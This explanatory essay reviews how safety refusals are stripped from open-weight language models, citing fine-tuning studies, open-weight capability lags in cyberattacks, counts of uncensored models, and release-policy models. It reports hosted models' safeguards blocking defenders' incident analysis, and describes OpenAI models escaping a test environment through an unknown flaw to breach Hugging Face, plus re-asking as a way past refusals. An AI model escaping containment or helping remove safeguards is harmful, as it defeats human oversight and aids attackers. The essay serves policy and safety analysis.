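*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares two known methods of weakening refusals in six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One method reduced performance on seven tests of ordinary ability by an average of 13.4%, and the other by 2.2%. The more damaging method also made the models much more likely to introduce factual errors when they summarized a conversation. With this method, three of the six models became less useful for cyberattacks,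 even though they refused less often.

A falling refusal rate can therefore exaggerate how dangerous an altered model has become. But a person who wants capable help can choose the alteration that damages the model less. After either alteration, the models still refused between 10% and 71% of harmful requests. The largest of these models is about 1/200 the size of the largest recent open-weight release, so the figures may not apply to the models that matter most.

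### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI tested a much larger model and assumed an attacker with far more resources. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and others to be as good as possible at biology or cybersecurity.

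Removing the refusals was easy even without the specialist training. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

The biology results show the difference between unlocking an ability and creating one. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the estimated 20% for human experts. On questions about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

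Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

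In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference because the released model had never refused the test tasks. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from poor use of time and tools rather than a lack of security knowledge, and more security training did little to correct them.

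OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the altered model stayed below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This result warrants caution because OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets or better tools might have drawn out more ability. They also compared their altered model with unaltered rivals, which probably overstates how far gpt-oss would advance what attackers could already do with open-weight models. The comparison with o3 dates from 2025, so it offers no reassurance about stronger models released since.

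The study also reports a less encouraging result on filtered data. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed far more of the relevant text, because halving a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from.

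*Open Technical Problems* lists gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had published the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. The closest equivalent in 2026 was a government test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the hosted version, which the two agencies did not train to be more dangerous. Even without such training, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

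### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

An altered open-weight model can be only about as capable as the best open-weight models available. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put these four to seven months behind hosted models at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

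The lag is the time between the release of a hosted model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. It did about as well on 70 short, single-skill tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives the lower figure of four months. The higher figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on.

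A short lag does not mean a small difference in ability, since hosted models can improve a great deal in a few months. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Kimi K3 results from July show how much ground open-weight models still had to make up:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
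| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on turning known software flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target program, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models finished it in six and seven of ten. The evaluators conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is weaker evidence about well-defended systems.

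These measurements cover only cyberattacks. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months, based on other groups' data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag for biological weapons is much less certain.

Running a model can be harder than removing its safeguards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Most individuals could not run it, but a company or criminal group that can rent the hardware could. Smaller models are inexpensive to use. At advertised prices, AISI's longest network runs cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

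Some of the strongest open-weight models hardly refuse at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks. CAISI found that the model blocked some biology questions, but fewer than US models did. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but asking again was enough to get past the refusals. Whether removing refusals takes one vector or ten examples hardly matters for such models. It matters more for a model like gpt-oss, whose developer had trained it extensively to refuse.

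### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want an altered model can download one instead of making it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates. It counted 12,360 collections of files connected with the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 of these were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies, which typically run on less powerful computers. The rest were mixtures of models or harmful datasets. The study also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model.

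*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, counted 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Comparing the two studies' totals cannot show growth because they counted different things. The most downloaded model in the earlier count, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer had not trained to refuse, so nobody had to alter it.

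Removing safeguards has also become easier for people without technical skills. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), journalists at the Financial Times used a public tool to remove the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama models in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator claims, according to the law firm Akerman, that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. That is more than *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found for all methods, so either at least one of the counts is incomplete or they use different definitions of an altered model.

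Downloads are also a poor measure of misuse. One person may download a model many times, and many users want fiction, pornography or fewer unnecessary refusals. When a model runs on a private computer, its developer has no record of what people ask it. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* therefore describes the evidence as anecdotal. The article cites a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives, and advice on a crime forum about using an altered model for scam calls. Neither example shows that an attack followed, or that the model supplied anything the person could not have found elsewhere.

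Researchers know fairly well how many language models have been altered, but not how many serious crimes those models made possible. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because private use is hard to observe.

### Refusals and the intrusion at Hugging Face

Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they say would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials it contained, within the company.

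The statement does not name the providers or give the number of blocked requests. No one ran a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much the refusals delayed the work, or how well a hosted model would have done it with its safeguards relaxed. Hugging Face used Z.ai's unaltered release of GLM-5.2, so the episode shows the value of having a capable open-weight model at hand, but not of removing a model's safeguards.

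The attack came from OpenAI's own models, not from an altered open-weight model. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its statement on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they had escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Commey adds that OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, and that its investigation in August identified an unreleased research model as the main cause. Because OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards itself, no outsider had needed to find a way around them.

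People nevertheless drew broad conclusions from the episode. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which depends on open models, told Fortune (2026) that leading American hosted models were dangerous to rely on during an attack. In a more measured statement, the company called the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own servers.

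Commey suggests another remedy, an emergency mode in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for identified responders and keeps a secure log of what they do. This would work only if the provider could verify a victim's identity quickly. ORF Middle East objects that the strongest American cyber models are available only to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody can predict which organisation will need them next.

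### Whether to release the weights

The case for withholding the most capable models' weights, or delaying their release, is that release is permanent and lets users modify a model after its developer has finished with it. AISI argues that the delay gives defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic, which hosts its models instead of releasing their weights, favours requirements that become stricter as models become more capable.

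Uren (2026), writing on the security site Lawfare, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting Mythos Preview moot. The July results suggest that this conclusion was premature, since Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in a test where the best hosted models did so about half the time. But if the lag stays at several months, withholding a model can only delay the spread of its abilities, and how useful that delay is depends on who has to wait for them.

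Commey's mathematical model makes this dependence explicit. A group that cannot use a withheld model may still get an equivalent one by theft, from a foreign developer or in some other way. If it does so at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt).

Release helps a group only to the extent that its members would otherwise lack a substitute. Commey's example assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate (λ) of 0.95 and defenders at 0.70. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one, so release would help a larger share of the defenders. Opportunistic attackers with no other route have a λ close to zero, so they would gain the most. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

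A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. This helps only if they put protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a head start of four months, this chance is about 50%. It rises to 70% with a full year. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, with μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, even a year gives only an 11% chance. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of a head start, and a developer would do better to check how many organisations have installed the protection.

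Supporters of open release argue that wide access strengthens defence. A hospital or small company can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to its own systems, and outside researchers can study how it works. Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument. OpenAI, which releases some weights and withholds others, also argues that models skilled at cyberattacks can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. But finding a weakness protects nobody until someone writes, tests and installs a fix, and there is little evidence of how often wider access leads to installed fixes. Developers also have commercial reasons for open release, and Meta has acknowledged that wide use of its Llama models benefits the company.

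The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan supports open-weight models while restricting exports of advanced chips. China promotes international open-source communities but regulates public AI services at home. Because neither of these two leading AI powers relies mainly on withholding weights, a developer in one that withholds its weights cannot assume that a developer in the other will do the same.

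Developers who release weights can still include safeguards. Even removable ones may deter casual misuse, though they may do little against a determined attacker. In one example, Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. This figure was not measured, and the real one may be much lower because thousands of altered copies are already available for download. When Commey varied 13 assumptions across 2,048 combinations, release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on how widely the assumptions vary. Permanent control came out best 7.7% of the time with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one.

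Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is meant to leave less for an attacker to unlock while keeping the benefits of open release. *Open Technical Problems* recommends combining filtering with other measures, such as training the model to resist tampering and limiting access for a period before full release.

The remaining proposal is to test a model with its safeguards removed before deciding whether to release it, as OpenAI did. The evidence on small changes strongly supports this, because the released version's refusal rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with an altered version. The test has to include specialist training as well as the removal of refusals, since a well-funded attacker could do both.

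The developer also has to decide what result would stop the release. One option is to compare the altered model with existing open-weight models and go ahead with the release if it adds little dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such decisions could still end in a dangerous model. If each release scores three points above the last on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases add 30 points, even though each step looks small. To avoid this, a developer needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.
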